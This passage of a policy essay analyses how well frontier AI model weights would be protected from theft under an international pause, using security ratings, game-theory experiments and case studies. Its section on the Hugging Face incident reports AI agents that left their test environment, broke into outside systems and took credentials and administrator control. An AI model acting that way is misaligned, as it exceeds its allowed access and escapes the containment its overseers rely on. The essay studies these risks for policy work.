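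Those months can still matter, and a theft would take them away. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

The dispute over Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell the routes apart. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that he also claimed the company had switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions against foreign companies that steal American intellectual property.

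Kratsios published no evidence, as Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) noted at the time. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. Others doubted that Fable could have been the main source, because the two launches were so close together. Transformer, which supports tighter controls on chip exports to China, concedes that nobody knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation.

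Who was right matters less for the weakest-link argument. Even if Kratsios was right, better protection of Anthropic's weights would not have stopped Moonshot, because the accusation concerned outputs and chips, and the company could have built K3 the way he described without taking any weights. If his critics were right, Moonshot relied more on its own work, and security at other companies would have made even less difference.

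AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested K3's hacking ability on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reported that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. K3 also helped with the attacks without refusing.

Of these routes, a pause would hinder independent development most. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, almost six times the limit in MIRI's draft, so a developer could not lawfully build a model like it from scratch. Leaked methods would matter less, because a developer using them would still have to stay under the limit.

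Distillation could continue under a limit on training. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens and the model in training used 50 billion weights at a time, training on all the exchanges would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the amount at which MIRI's draft begins to require approval. Sixteen H100s could do it in under four days. How much ability would carry over is unknown, but the limit would not prevent the attempt. Holders would need to restrict who could query their models and how much.

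Open-weight release depends entirely on what the agreement permits, and governments currently support it. On 23 July 2026, the day after Kratsios's accusation, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, signed a joint statement in favour of open-source AI with "strong security assurance". The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* quotes an analyst who thinks the phrase gives hesitant governments room to test models before adopting them. American practice also favours open release. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary review for hacking risk covers certain closed frontier models but reportedly no open-source ones so far.

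A ban on open release would have drawbacks. Gomes argues that open weights are one of the main routes to capable AI for countries that cannot train their own, and that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards unmonitored services and smuggled hardware. The argument is persuasive for models already public, since nobody can recall the copies. It is weaker for an unpublished model, because users have no unofficial copy to turn to until someone steals one. But if many people wanted the model and had no lawful access, a stolen copy would have more buyers.

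What a theft adds therefore depends on how soon the defector could get a similar model in some other way.

| Situation | Wait for a similar model without theft | What a theft adds |
|---|---|---|
| The race continues | About four months for general ability, four to seven for hacking | A lead of several months |
| Only the United States and China stop | Perhaps a couple of years | Up to a couple of years |
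| All states stop, and comparable weights are public | None | Almost nothing |
| All states stop, and comparable weights stay private | Years, or until the pause ends | The whole gap in ability, for as long as it lasts |

The objection succeeds in the third case. If the agreement lets any developer publish weights as capable as the ones that others protect, a thief gains almost nothing by breaking in. In the five-holder example, a holder that publishes its weights has a 100% chance of losing control of them, and stronger security at the other four cannot change that.

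A stolen copy gives a defector a real advantage when the protected model is well ahead of open models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI says its estimate of how far open models lag behind does not predict whether they will make the same jumps. Zhang notes that Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release because of concerns about hacking. While no open model matched it, a small group that stole it would have had a model it could neither download nor buy. If a pause began at such a time and barred the release of comparable open models, that advantage would last for years. The parties would then have good reason to pay for strong security, but only if they had first agreed that none of them could publish the weights of a comparable model.

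## How well today's holders protect their weights

An agreement has a weakest link only if some holders of valuable weights are easier to steal from than others. No public measurement compares their security. The available evidence is mostly developers' promises, outsiders' ratings of those promises, and a few known incidents.

### Who holds frontier weights

In late 2026 the main holders of frontier or near-frontier weights are companies in the United States and China.

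| Kind of holder | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that keep their best weights private | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta | No reliable public information | None known at the frontier |
| Developers that publish some or all of their leading weights | Few at this level | Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu | Mistral (France) |
| Cloud companies that run models for customers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alibaba | Smaller hosts |

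Chinese developers publish much of their best work. Alibaba's Qwen models are widely used around the world, and Baidu now releases weights after first keeping its models closed, according to Stanford HAI, a university institute. The public models are good but not the best. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation rates the model, which Z.ai published in June 2026, close in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

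A thief gains little from public weights, so the holders that matter most today are the five American developers in the first row, the cloud companies that run their models, and anyone else with a private copy. Even at those developers, models more than about six months old may be no better than the public ones.

Cloud companies are harder to classify than developers. Amazon and Microsoft run other companies' models, so the weights are on their machines. But a host fully counts as a holder only if its staff, or a thief with the same access, could obtain a usable copy.

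Most outside testing need not create another holder of the weights. Testers can work over a network or examine a model that is already public, as testers did with DeepSeek V4-Pro for UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No public register shows how often developers give testers a private copy.

### What developers promise

Developers' own statements mostly describe what they intend to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These frameworks are company policies for managing severe risks, including theft of weights, as models improve. Most such measures are voluntary.

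The frameworks differ greatly in how much they commit a company to. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to describe the protection that more capable models should have, while xAI wrote only that it had implemented "appropriate information security standards". Neither statement reports the results of a security test. Thiergart was more specific about actual defences, guessing that most frontier developers stood between SL2 and SL3 in May 2025.

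Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks for the organization SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% if the company did not mention it to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Vague wording, such as "we may consider", earned less than a firm promise. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

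Companies' scores for security measures against weight theft varied widely. Amazon received 74% for almost three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft received 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, and Meta 10%. xAI and the South Korean company Naver received 0%.

Stelling and colleagues separately scored how clearly each company described the level of security it needed to reach. Meta scored 75%, although it had described few measures for reaching that level. OpenAI had described its measures in more detail but scored only 10%, because it did not state what would count as sufficient. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest at 90%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which is a reason to treat that score with some caution.

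Few companies offered evidence that their measures would be enough. Amazon scored 50% on this criterion, partly because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its protections. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 25%, and the other eight companies scored 10% or less.

All of these scores are based on documents. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company with strong defences and a thin framework would score badly, while one that made detailed promises and broke them would score well. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A company may also withhold details because they would help an attacker. xAI's 0% therefore means that its framework gives outsiders no basis for trusting its defences, not that it has none.

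Frameworks also change. Anthropic's scores are for a policy from May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026.

### Broader ratings and independent audits

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers Chinese companies as well as American and European ones. Seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, which the institute collected until 3 June 2026.

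None of the index's 37 indicators is specifically about protecting weights. The closest is perhaps whether a company pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities in its systems. The grades therefore describe a company's general approach to safety, and a company that protects its weights poorly against theft could still get a high grade.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute: overall safety grade | Stelling and colleagues: published security commitments |
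|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 40% for measures |
| OpenAI | C | 40% for measures, 10% for stating the required level |
| Google DeepMind | C | 75% for stating the required level |
| Meta | D+ | 10% for measures, 75% for stating the required level |
| Z.ai | D- | No framework, despite a promise to publish one |
| Alibaba | D- | No framework |
| xAI | F | 0% for measures |
| DeepSeek | F | No framework |
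| Mistral | F | No framework, despite a promise to publish one |

The three leading American developers do best on general safety, and most of the Chinese and European companies disclose little. But xAI, which is also American, has a lower grade than the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba. The table does not show which company's weights would be easiest to steal.

An independent audit would be stronger evidence because an outsider would check the systems themselves. Only Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks described outside verification of their security in substance, and Stelling and colleagues scored each company at 25% for it. Anthropic mentioned planned audits but had not made them mandatory. OpenAI required audits for models in its High capability category but gave no detail for the Critical category above it.

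Some outside testing takes place. Irregular, a security company whose staff helped to write *AI Security Priorities*, sells simulated attacks and security audits to frontier developers and governments. Private results may help the client fix problems, but they give other parties to an agreement nothing to rely on. There is also no settled method for this testing. Drawing on interviews and a workshop, *AI Security Priorities* lists audit protocols for AI companies and specifications for high-level simulated attacks as work still to be done. Irregular would profit from more demand for such work, as its staff disclose, so its view of the need is not impartial.

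### Leaks, insiders and copied outputs

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of frontier weight theft. The *International AI Safety Report* found the same for the period up to December 2025. Several known cases resemble weight theft but differ from it in ways that matter for the argument.

In both leaks on RAND's list, someone who had legitimately received a model passed it on. Meta had shared its 2023 model with approved researchers. Mistral's chief executive attributed the 2024 leak to an employee of a customer with early access. The leaks support RAND's warning about less secure copies and suggest that a rule covering only developers would miss some of the risk.

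Insiders have also taken secrets other than weights. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Such secrets could help a rival train its own models, but it would still have to get the chips and do the training. A trusted employee could misuse access to weights in the same way.

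Distillation copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers, without taking weights or internal documents. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six AI companies based in China had used it on a large scale to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If the agencies are right, this is slight evidence that the six companies did not have stolen copies of the same models, since a company with the weights would have less need to collect answers. However, the companies might have had stolen copies but lacked the chips to run them at scale, or an intelligence service might have stolen the weights and not shared them.

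### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. It had meant to keep both models off the open internet. The agents were looking for answers to the test, Fortune (2026) reported.

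OpenAI published its technical report on the incident in August. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents in a separate test also gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research cloud and obtained access tokens for the service that manages its secrets.

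This was an unauthorized intrusion, but not a known theft of frontier weights. OpenAI does not list weights among the losses at Hugging Face. Administrator control of part of a research network also does not by itself show that the agents could reach OpenAI's most valuable models.

The more useful evidence for the weakest-link argument is how long OpenAI took to respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI's account allows a fairly exact timeline:

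| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call advise that OpenAI need not stop the test. |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have had administrator control of a research service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face. |
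| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion. |

Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

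Agents had some internet access for 11 days before a detection led OpenAI to identify the problem. Even at ten megabits per second, a terabyte of weights takes about nine days to move, so a thief who had reached the weights and found a comparable route out could have finished before anyone responded. This comparison considers only the time available, since a limit on outgoing data or a separate alarm around the weights might have stopped the transfer.

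The incident also differs from an ordinary theft in ways that may make OpenAI's security look worse than it is. OpenAI itself had placed the agents inside its research environment, so they did not have to get in from outside. A company may also guard its most valuable weights more closely than a test environment. But the agents were not trying to steal weights, and a thief would have searched for them.

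OpenAI's response shows how many copies a single developer may need to track. By 23 July, the company had locked down the weights of the research model's family. It then found another little-used checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights, and shut it down on 29 July. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations in the research systems and began changing the encryption keys. A thief could therefore take a model from any of several places within one holder's systems, and the least secure may be a copy that few people use.

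OpenAI has since tightened its network limits and expanded its monitoring. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings about the incident, but the warning-time estimate is OpenAI's own, and an outside test would be better evidence.

OpenAI's report describes actual failures, so it is more informative about security than a framework is. But it isn't a good reason to rank OpenAI below its competitors, since another developer could have suffered a similar intrusion and kept it secret or failed to notice it.

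### How much a clean record proves

The lack of known thefts would be reassuring if victims always noticed a theft and disclosed it. Let p be the yearly chance of a theft at each holder, q the chance that a theft becomes public, and n the number of holders multiplied by the number of years. If the risks are constant and independent, the chance of seeing no public theft is:

(1 − pq)^n

Consider five holders over three years, so that n is 15. The risks below are the invented ones from the earlier five-holder example.

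| Share of thefts that become public | Chance of a clean record if p is 2% | Chance of a clean record if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 4% |
| One in ten | 97% | 74% |

If every theft became public, a clean record would be about 21 times as likely at the low risk as at the high one. If only one in ten did, it would be 1.3 times as likely, so the record would barely help distinguish secure holders from insecure ones.

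The share of thefts that become public is unknown, but it is probably small for state operations, since RAND's experts had seen few of those become public. A theft leaves the original weights in place, so even the victim may not notice. Criminals and activists are more likely than states to reveal a theft, by selling or publishing the model, so the absence of publicly known thefts is better evidence that they haven't stolen weights than that states haven't.

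Developers also lack a good way to share information about security incidents and threat intelligence. The people consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked trusted systems for sharing this information second in importance among the areas they considered. Without such systems, a developer that learns of an attack may have no safe way to warn the others.

Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Defenders can use similar models to repair their systems, but a holder that withstood the attackers of 2024 may not withstand attackers with these tools.

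### Chinese developers and state programmes

Far less is known about security at Chinese developers. Of the three Chinese companies in the *AI Safety Index*, only Z.ai answered the survey. The institute credits Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and Alibaba with a safety strategy that involves its security team. These findings don't show what kind of thief either company could stop. Moonshot is not in the index or the ratings by Stelling and colleagues.

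The low grades partly reflect a lack of disclosure. A Chinese company may protect its systems well under rules or arrangements that outsiders cannot see. It may also have private models that are better than its released ones, in which case the security of the private models already matters.

This uncertainty could matter more during a pause. Developers that publish their best weights have had less need to protect the finished files from theft. If an agreement barred them from publishing new models above the danger threshold, they would have to guard such models for years, and their current openness is no evidence of how well they could do it.

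State programmes are harder still to assess. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta moved away from earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, while xAI and Mistral also sought defence work. It notes US allegations that leading Chinese developers have military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. Any military customer that keeps the weights on its own machines also becomes a holder.

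A classified network could protect a copy of the weights better than a commercial network could. But it could also have old equipment or many users, and its operator would be unlikely to publish its failures. There is no public count of the frontier weights that state agencies hold, or public rating of how well they protect them.

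## Why a party may leave its security weak

Every party to an agreement suffers if one holder loses its weights, but each party pays for its own security. A party that considers only its own costs and benefits may spend too little, even if it wants the agreement to succeed. It may prefer to let the others pay, or it may be willing to pay but doubt that the others will.

### Baggage from another airline

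Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, model an airline deciding whether to screen the bags it checks in. Screening stops a bomb in those bags, but not one in a bag that arrives from another airline. In the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, someone in Malta checked in a bag containing the bomb. The bag reached Pan Am flight 103 in London by way of Frankfurt, and nobody inspected it at either of the later airports.

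In the simplest version, two identical airlines decide without consulting each other. Screening costs c, and an explosion costs the airline that suffers it L. An airline that does not screen has a chance p of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a chance q of passing one on that explodes on the other airline's plane. A second explosion adds no further loss. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, p is 20%, q is 10%, L is 1,000 and c is 185, which gives these expected costs:

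| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 screens** | Each: c = 185 | Airline 1: c + qL = 285; Airline 2: pL = 200 |
| **Airline 1 does not screen** | Airline 1: pL = 200; Airline 2: c + qL = 285 | Each: pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

If airline 2 screens, airline 1 should screen too as long as c is less than pL, or 200. If airline 2 does not screen, airline 1 has to compare c + qL with pL + (1 − p)qL. Screening is then worthwhile only if:

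c < pL(1 − q) = 180

The most an airline will pay for screening is lower when the other airline doesn't screen, because a transferred bag can still destroy its plane. A cost of 185 falls between the two limits, so each airline will screen only if the other does. It is therefore stable for both to screen or for neither to, although each airline's expected cost is 185 if both screen and 280 if neither does.

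At other screening costs, an airline's best choice doesn't depend on what the other does. Below 180, both screen. At 250, neither screens, because an airline saves 50 by not screening if the other screens and 70 if the other doesn't. Each ends up paying 280, when each could have paid 250 if both had screened. This is free-riding, and an airline still wouldn't screen if the other promised to.

### From bombs to stolen weights

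A bomb explodes on only one plane, so adding more airlines hardly changes how much screening is worth to each one. With ten airlines and the same probabilities, an airline would still pay up to 180.9 for screening if none of the others screened. A computer virus, however, can spread from one unprotected machine to all the others, so in Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, the incentive to protect a machine shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

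Stolen weights are more like the virus, because a defector with one copy can threaten every party. To adapt the network version, suppose that a theft anywhere costs every party L, that p is the chance of a theft from an unprotected party, and that good security removes this chance entirely. If k other parties are unprotected, a party gains from paying for security only if:

c < pL(1 − p)^k

The last factor is the chance that none of the k unprotected parties loses its weights. If any of them does, the harm happens anyway and the careful party has wasted the money it spent on security.

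The table below applies this formula to five parties with different security costs. The numbers are invented, with p at 20% and L at 1,000.

| Other parties still unprotected | Most that a party would pay | Cost to the next party |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82 | 75 |
| 3 | 102 | 95 |
| 2 | 128 | 120 |
| 1 | 160 | 150 |
| 0 | 200 | 190 |

The party with the lowest cost pays 75 even though nobody else has acted. Its decision makes security worthwhile for the next party, and so on until all five are secure. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out when such cascades occur among unequal parties.

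If the first party's cost were 85 instead of 75, no party would gain by going first, so nobody would start, even though securing all five would cost 640 in total and prevent about 3,360 in expected harm. Free-riding is also possible. If the last party's cost were 250, it would refuse to pay even after the other four had secured their weights, although its security would then save each of the five parties 200.

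A party has more reason to protect its weights if everyone else has done so, because its own weakness then determines whether a theft happens. Parties that secure their weights early can therefore lead others to do the same, provided that security benefits those others more than it burdens them. Vaccination creates the opposite incentive, since a person has less reason to get vaccinated if everyone nearby is immune.

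### When every party would match the others

The minimum-effort game removes the temptation to free-ride. It turns Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule into a game that people can play for money. In the version that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested, each player secretly chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns:

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

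Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

Each of the seven levels is stable if everyone chooses it. A player who goes one step above the rest pays ten cents more and gains nothing, while one who goes a step below saves ten cents and loses twenty. Everyone prefers that all choose 7, and nobody would gain by choosing less if the others chose 7, so the only obstacle is doubt about what the others will choose.

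That doubt grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is the better choice only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. A player with one partner therefore needs to be just over 50% confident in that partner, while a player with 14 others who choose independently needs to be more than 95% confident in each of them.

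The minimum-effort game describes the theft of model weights well only if a single thief always finds the holder with the weakest security. Kunreuther and Heal also discuss a burglar who sees an alarm on one house and moves to the next, which leaves the first house safe. A party cannot protect itself by diverting a thief to another holder, because weights stolen from that holder threaten it too.

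The network version of interdependent security fits weight theft better overall than the minimum-effort game does, because several thieves may attack at once, and then every holder's security matters. It also allows for a party whose security costs more than it is worth to that party, which the minimum-effort game rules out. Its main simplification is to treat security as all or nothing. RAND's graded levels look more like the minimum-effort game's choice from 1 to 7, and parties could all settle on a level that is too low.

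### How students played the game

Van Huyck and his colleagues recruited undergraduates at Texas A&M University and put them in groups of 14 to 16. The students could not talk to each other, and after each round the experimenters announced only the group's lowest effort. A student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session (Crawford 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*).

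The students' first choices varied widely. After the third round, the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups, and by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing 1. The experimenters then made effort free for some of the same groups. 84% of these students chose 7 immediately, and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds. The period of free effort had not built lasting trust, so security might weaken again after a subsidy for it ends.

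Pairs did much better. Of 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 settled on an effort of 7. When students changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend, so keeping the same partner mattered as well as being in a small group.

In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) combined these results with later experiments that used similar games. The table gives the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round.

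| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

The sharp drop from two players to three is discouraging for an agreement with many parties, but more encouraging for one that starts with two, as MIRI's draft would with the United States and China.

### Adding members slowly

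Weber tested whether a group that starts as a pair can keep its high effort as it grows. In five sessions, 12 students played together from the start, and the lowest effort fell to 1 every time. In nine other sessions, two students played several rounds first, and Weber then added the rest, nearly always one at a time. The newcomers had seen the lowest effort in every earlier round, and everyone knew this.

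When the nine growing groups reached 12 members, the lowest effort was still 7 in three of them, between 3 and 5 in another three, and down to 1 in the last three. Weber also ran three sessions in which newcomers did not know the group's history, and in all three the lowest effort had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members. Slow growth helped only when newcomers had seen that the existing members were reliable.

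In one group, the lowest effort choice fell by one as new members joined, until several players began to expect the drop and lowered their own choices in advance. Parties to an agreement might likewise lower their own security in advance if they had to relax their security rules for the first few states that joined.

People also seem to underestimate how slowly a group should grow. In a related experiment, Weber let four managers set the pace, and all four added members too quickly at first. Two started again more slowly and ended up with 12-member groups whose lowest efforts were 6 and 7.

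### Leaving out the low contributors

*Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) studied games in which players could choose their partners. Groups of 8 or 24 played for 30 rounds. In each round, players chose an effort and named the people they wanted to play with, and two players interacted only if both agreed. A player's earnings depended on the lowest effort among those partners and rose with the number of partners, so refusing someone meant giving up the extra earnings from having another partner.

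When players could not choose their partners, groups drifted towards low effort, and no group of 24 ever coordinated on the highest level, 7. In groups of both sizes that could choose, everyone was soon choosing 7 and playing with everyone else, and total earnings were 40% to 60% higher. In the early rounds, players who chose high effort refused to play with those who chose low effort, who then raised theirs. After that, hardly anyone needed to refuse a partner.

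The payoffs explain why refusal worked. Suppose that in a group of eight, seven players choose 7 and one chooses 1. A player who chose 7 and refuses the one who chose 1 keeps six of seven possible partners and earns 111 points. Accepting that person would reduce the player's earnings to 10.

Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2020), in *Excludability*, also found that excluding the lowest contributor raised contributions in team production. The effect was particularly strong where output depended on the average or highest effort, so it may be weaker where output depends on the lowest effort.

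Neither experiment tests the hardest part of excluding a state, which is that an expelled state keeps its model weights. In the laboratory, a player whom others refuse to play with can no longer reduce their earnings. The threat of exclusion might persuade a state to improve its security, but if the threat fails, the state's weights can still be stolen after it is expelled.

### What students can show about states

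In the minimum-effort game experiments, every player wanted the same outcome and could see it in a simple table, but large groups still failed to reach it. Similarly, parties to an AI agreement may not protect their model weights even if all of them would benefit.

The experimental numbers do not apply to states. The students chose alone and in silence, while governments can negotiate, sign commitments and punish those who break them. Communication would probably help, though Weber notes that large groups struggle to coordinate even when they can talk. A government's decision also passes through ministries and companies that may disagree. The students had equal payoffs and knew them exactly, whereas parties will differ in what they stand to lose and may conceal it.

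States would have a harder task in other ways. The experimenters announced the group's true lowest effort after every round, but no one can tell states how secure the weakest holder really is. Students could also learn from a bad round that cost them about a dollar, whereas a theft of weights cannot be undone. Weber's successful groups depended on a visible record of high effort. An agreement could provide such a record only if parties could check each other's security.

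### Motives outside the games

Unequal stakes make a weak link more likely. In the formula for five parties, a party that expects half as much harm from a theft will pay half as much to prevent it. A government might have joined the agreement for trade or good relations while doubting that superintelligence is near. Kunreuther and Heal show that parties with different costs can settle into an arrangement where one pays for security and the other doesn't. In the airline example, if screening costs one airline 150 and the other 250, only the first will screen, and neither has reason to change.

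Incentives also differ inside each party. A private developer pays for guards, secure hardware and background checks, and it loses some of its commercial advantage if a thief copies its model. But other people bear most of the harm that results from damage to the agreement. The developer may therefore have sound business reasons to spend much less on security than its own government would want.

Security also slows research. Staff work more slowly if they cannot copy weights to a convenient machine, connect a test system to the internet or give a new colleague access without approval. They notice these delays every day, while a theft may never happen. A company in a race also has an interest in restarting work quickly after a security incident. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding agents in control of a research service, though this may not have been the reason.

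A pause would weaken this motive, since a delay matters less when no competitor is allowed to train a better model. But the motive would remain for a party that was cheating, or one that expected the pause to end soon and wanted to be ready.

Some parties may also want their rivals' models to leak, whereas the games treat a loss at one player as harmful to the rest. A party that is behind could gain from a leak at the leading developer, because it might obtain the model and the leader would lose its advantage. It would have to weigh that gain against the danger from other defectors who might also get the model. Such a party could guard its own weights well but say nothing about a flaw it found in a rival's systems.

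Governments with strong intelligence services have a further reason not to share the flaw, because their own spies may be using it and would lose access. The same reasoning could lead them to oppose better security for everyone, even though their own holders would benefit.

### Letting a friend steal the weights

A party could also deliberately leave a holder's security weak so that an ally or proxy can take the model weights. This would let the party give away the model while claiming it was stolen.

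Suppose a party wants to continue training beyond the agreed limit, but inspectors monitor its data centres. A friendly state outside the agreement has plenty of chips but no frontier model. The party leaves an old copy of its weights on a poorly protected server and makes sure the friendly state knows where to look. That state takes the copy, continues the training beyond the inspectors' reach, and secretly shares the results. The party has not done the training itself or openly broken a rule against sharing weights. A company or criminal group under the party's influence could act as the go-between.

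Inspectors would find much the same evidence after a deniable transfer as after an ordinary theft: a badly protected copy, a missed warning and a thief who denies everything. The party's officials also hold the computer logs and decide which employees outsiders may question. If an intelligence service stole the weights from a company in its own country, the company's staff could truthfully say they knew nothing about it.

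Honest organizations make mistakes that look suspicious afterwards. In the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert, but there is no sign that anyone there wanted the intrusion. If a similar series of errors had ended with frontier weights in the hands of an American ally, other governments would have found it hard to believe it was an accident.

Inspectors would need strong evidence to accuse a party of deliberately letting its weights be stolen. As a rough illustration, suppose they initially believe that one in ten thefts from a party is a disguised transfer and the rest result from negligence. They then find a clue that is twice as likely if the theft was deliberately allowed, such as an alarm that someone switched off the day before. Their estimate should rise from 10% to about 18%. To reach 90%, they would need evidence 81 times as likely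 under a deliberate transfer as under negligence. A series of thefts that all benefited the same friend might provide it, but the friend would already have the weights.

The obvious remedy is to make the careless party pay for the harm to others, but the difficulty of tracing a cause weakens this too. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that in their two-airline example, such a rule would raise the highest cost at which screening is worthwhile from 200 to 300. But they doubt that it would work well in practice, because finding the cause of a loss can be slow and expensive. After the Lockerbie bombing, forensic experts needed many months to establish which bag had held the bomb and where the bag had come from. The theft of a file may be harder to trace, because a thief who copies it may leave nothing behind, while the Lockerbie experts had wreckage to examine.

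Deniable transfers may still be rare. A party that gives its weights to a friend cannot control what the friend does with them, and the friend may guard them badly or turn against the party. If the friend only needs to use the model, the party can keep the weights and offer secret access over a network. A transfer makes the most sense if the friend has to train the model further or expects to lose network access.

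Because intent is hard to prove, an agreement that punished only deliberate transfers would rarely punish anyone. Parties could instead hold a state responsible for any theft that followed a failure to meet an agreed security standard, whether or not the failure was deliberate. This rule would give negligent parties a reason to improve their security, but it would not cover a party that met the standard and then secretly gave someone access.

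## A common minimum of security for all holders

Parties have to write a minimum security standard before they can hold each other responsible for failing to meet it. A duty to protect weights "adequately" would be easy to sign, but after a theft two governments could argue for years about whether the victim had complied. The standard therefore has to specify which models it covers, which attackers a holder must be able to stop, who counts as a holder, when the duty begins, and what a holder must report after a theft.

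### What the text would have to settle

The simplest way to choose the models is by the computing power used to train them, which inspectors would be measuring anyway. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Any such threshold goes out of date as training methods improve, so one proposal would have parties meet at least once a year to revise it. The review also cites two researchers who favour revisions as often as every couple of months.

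A compute threshold also does not account for what is already public, so a security floor could include an exemption for models that are no more capable than a public one. An outside body would have to compare the models, because a holder that wanted to save money on security would have a reason to understate its own model's capabilities.

The minimum also has to cover every copy from which someone could rebuild the model, including compressed versions and old checkpoints like the one OpenAI found in July 2026. Training methods probably need a separate rule, because a person can memorize a method but not a terabyte of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal such methods and proposes five levels of protection, which rely mainly on dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it.

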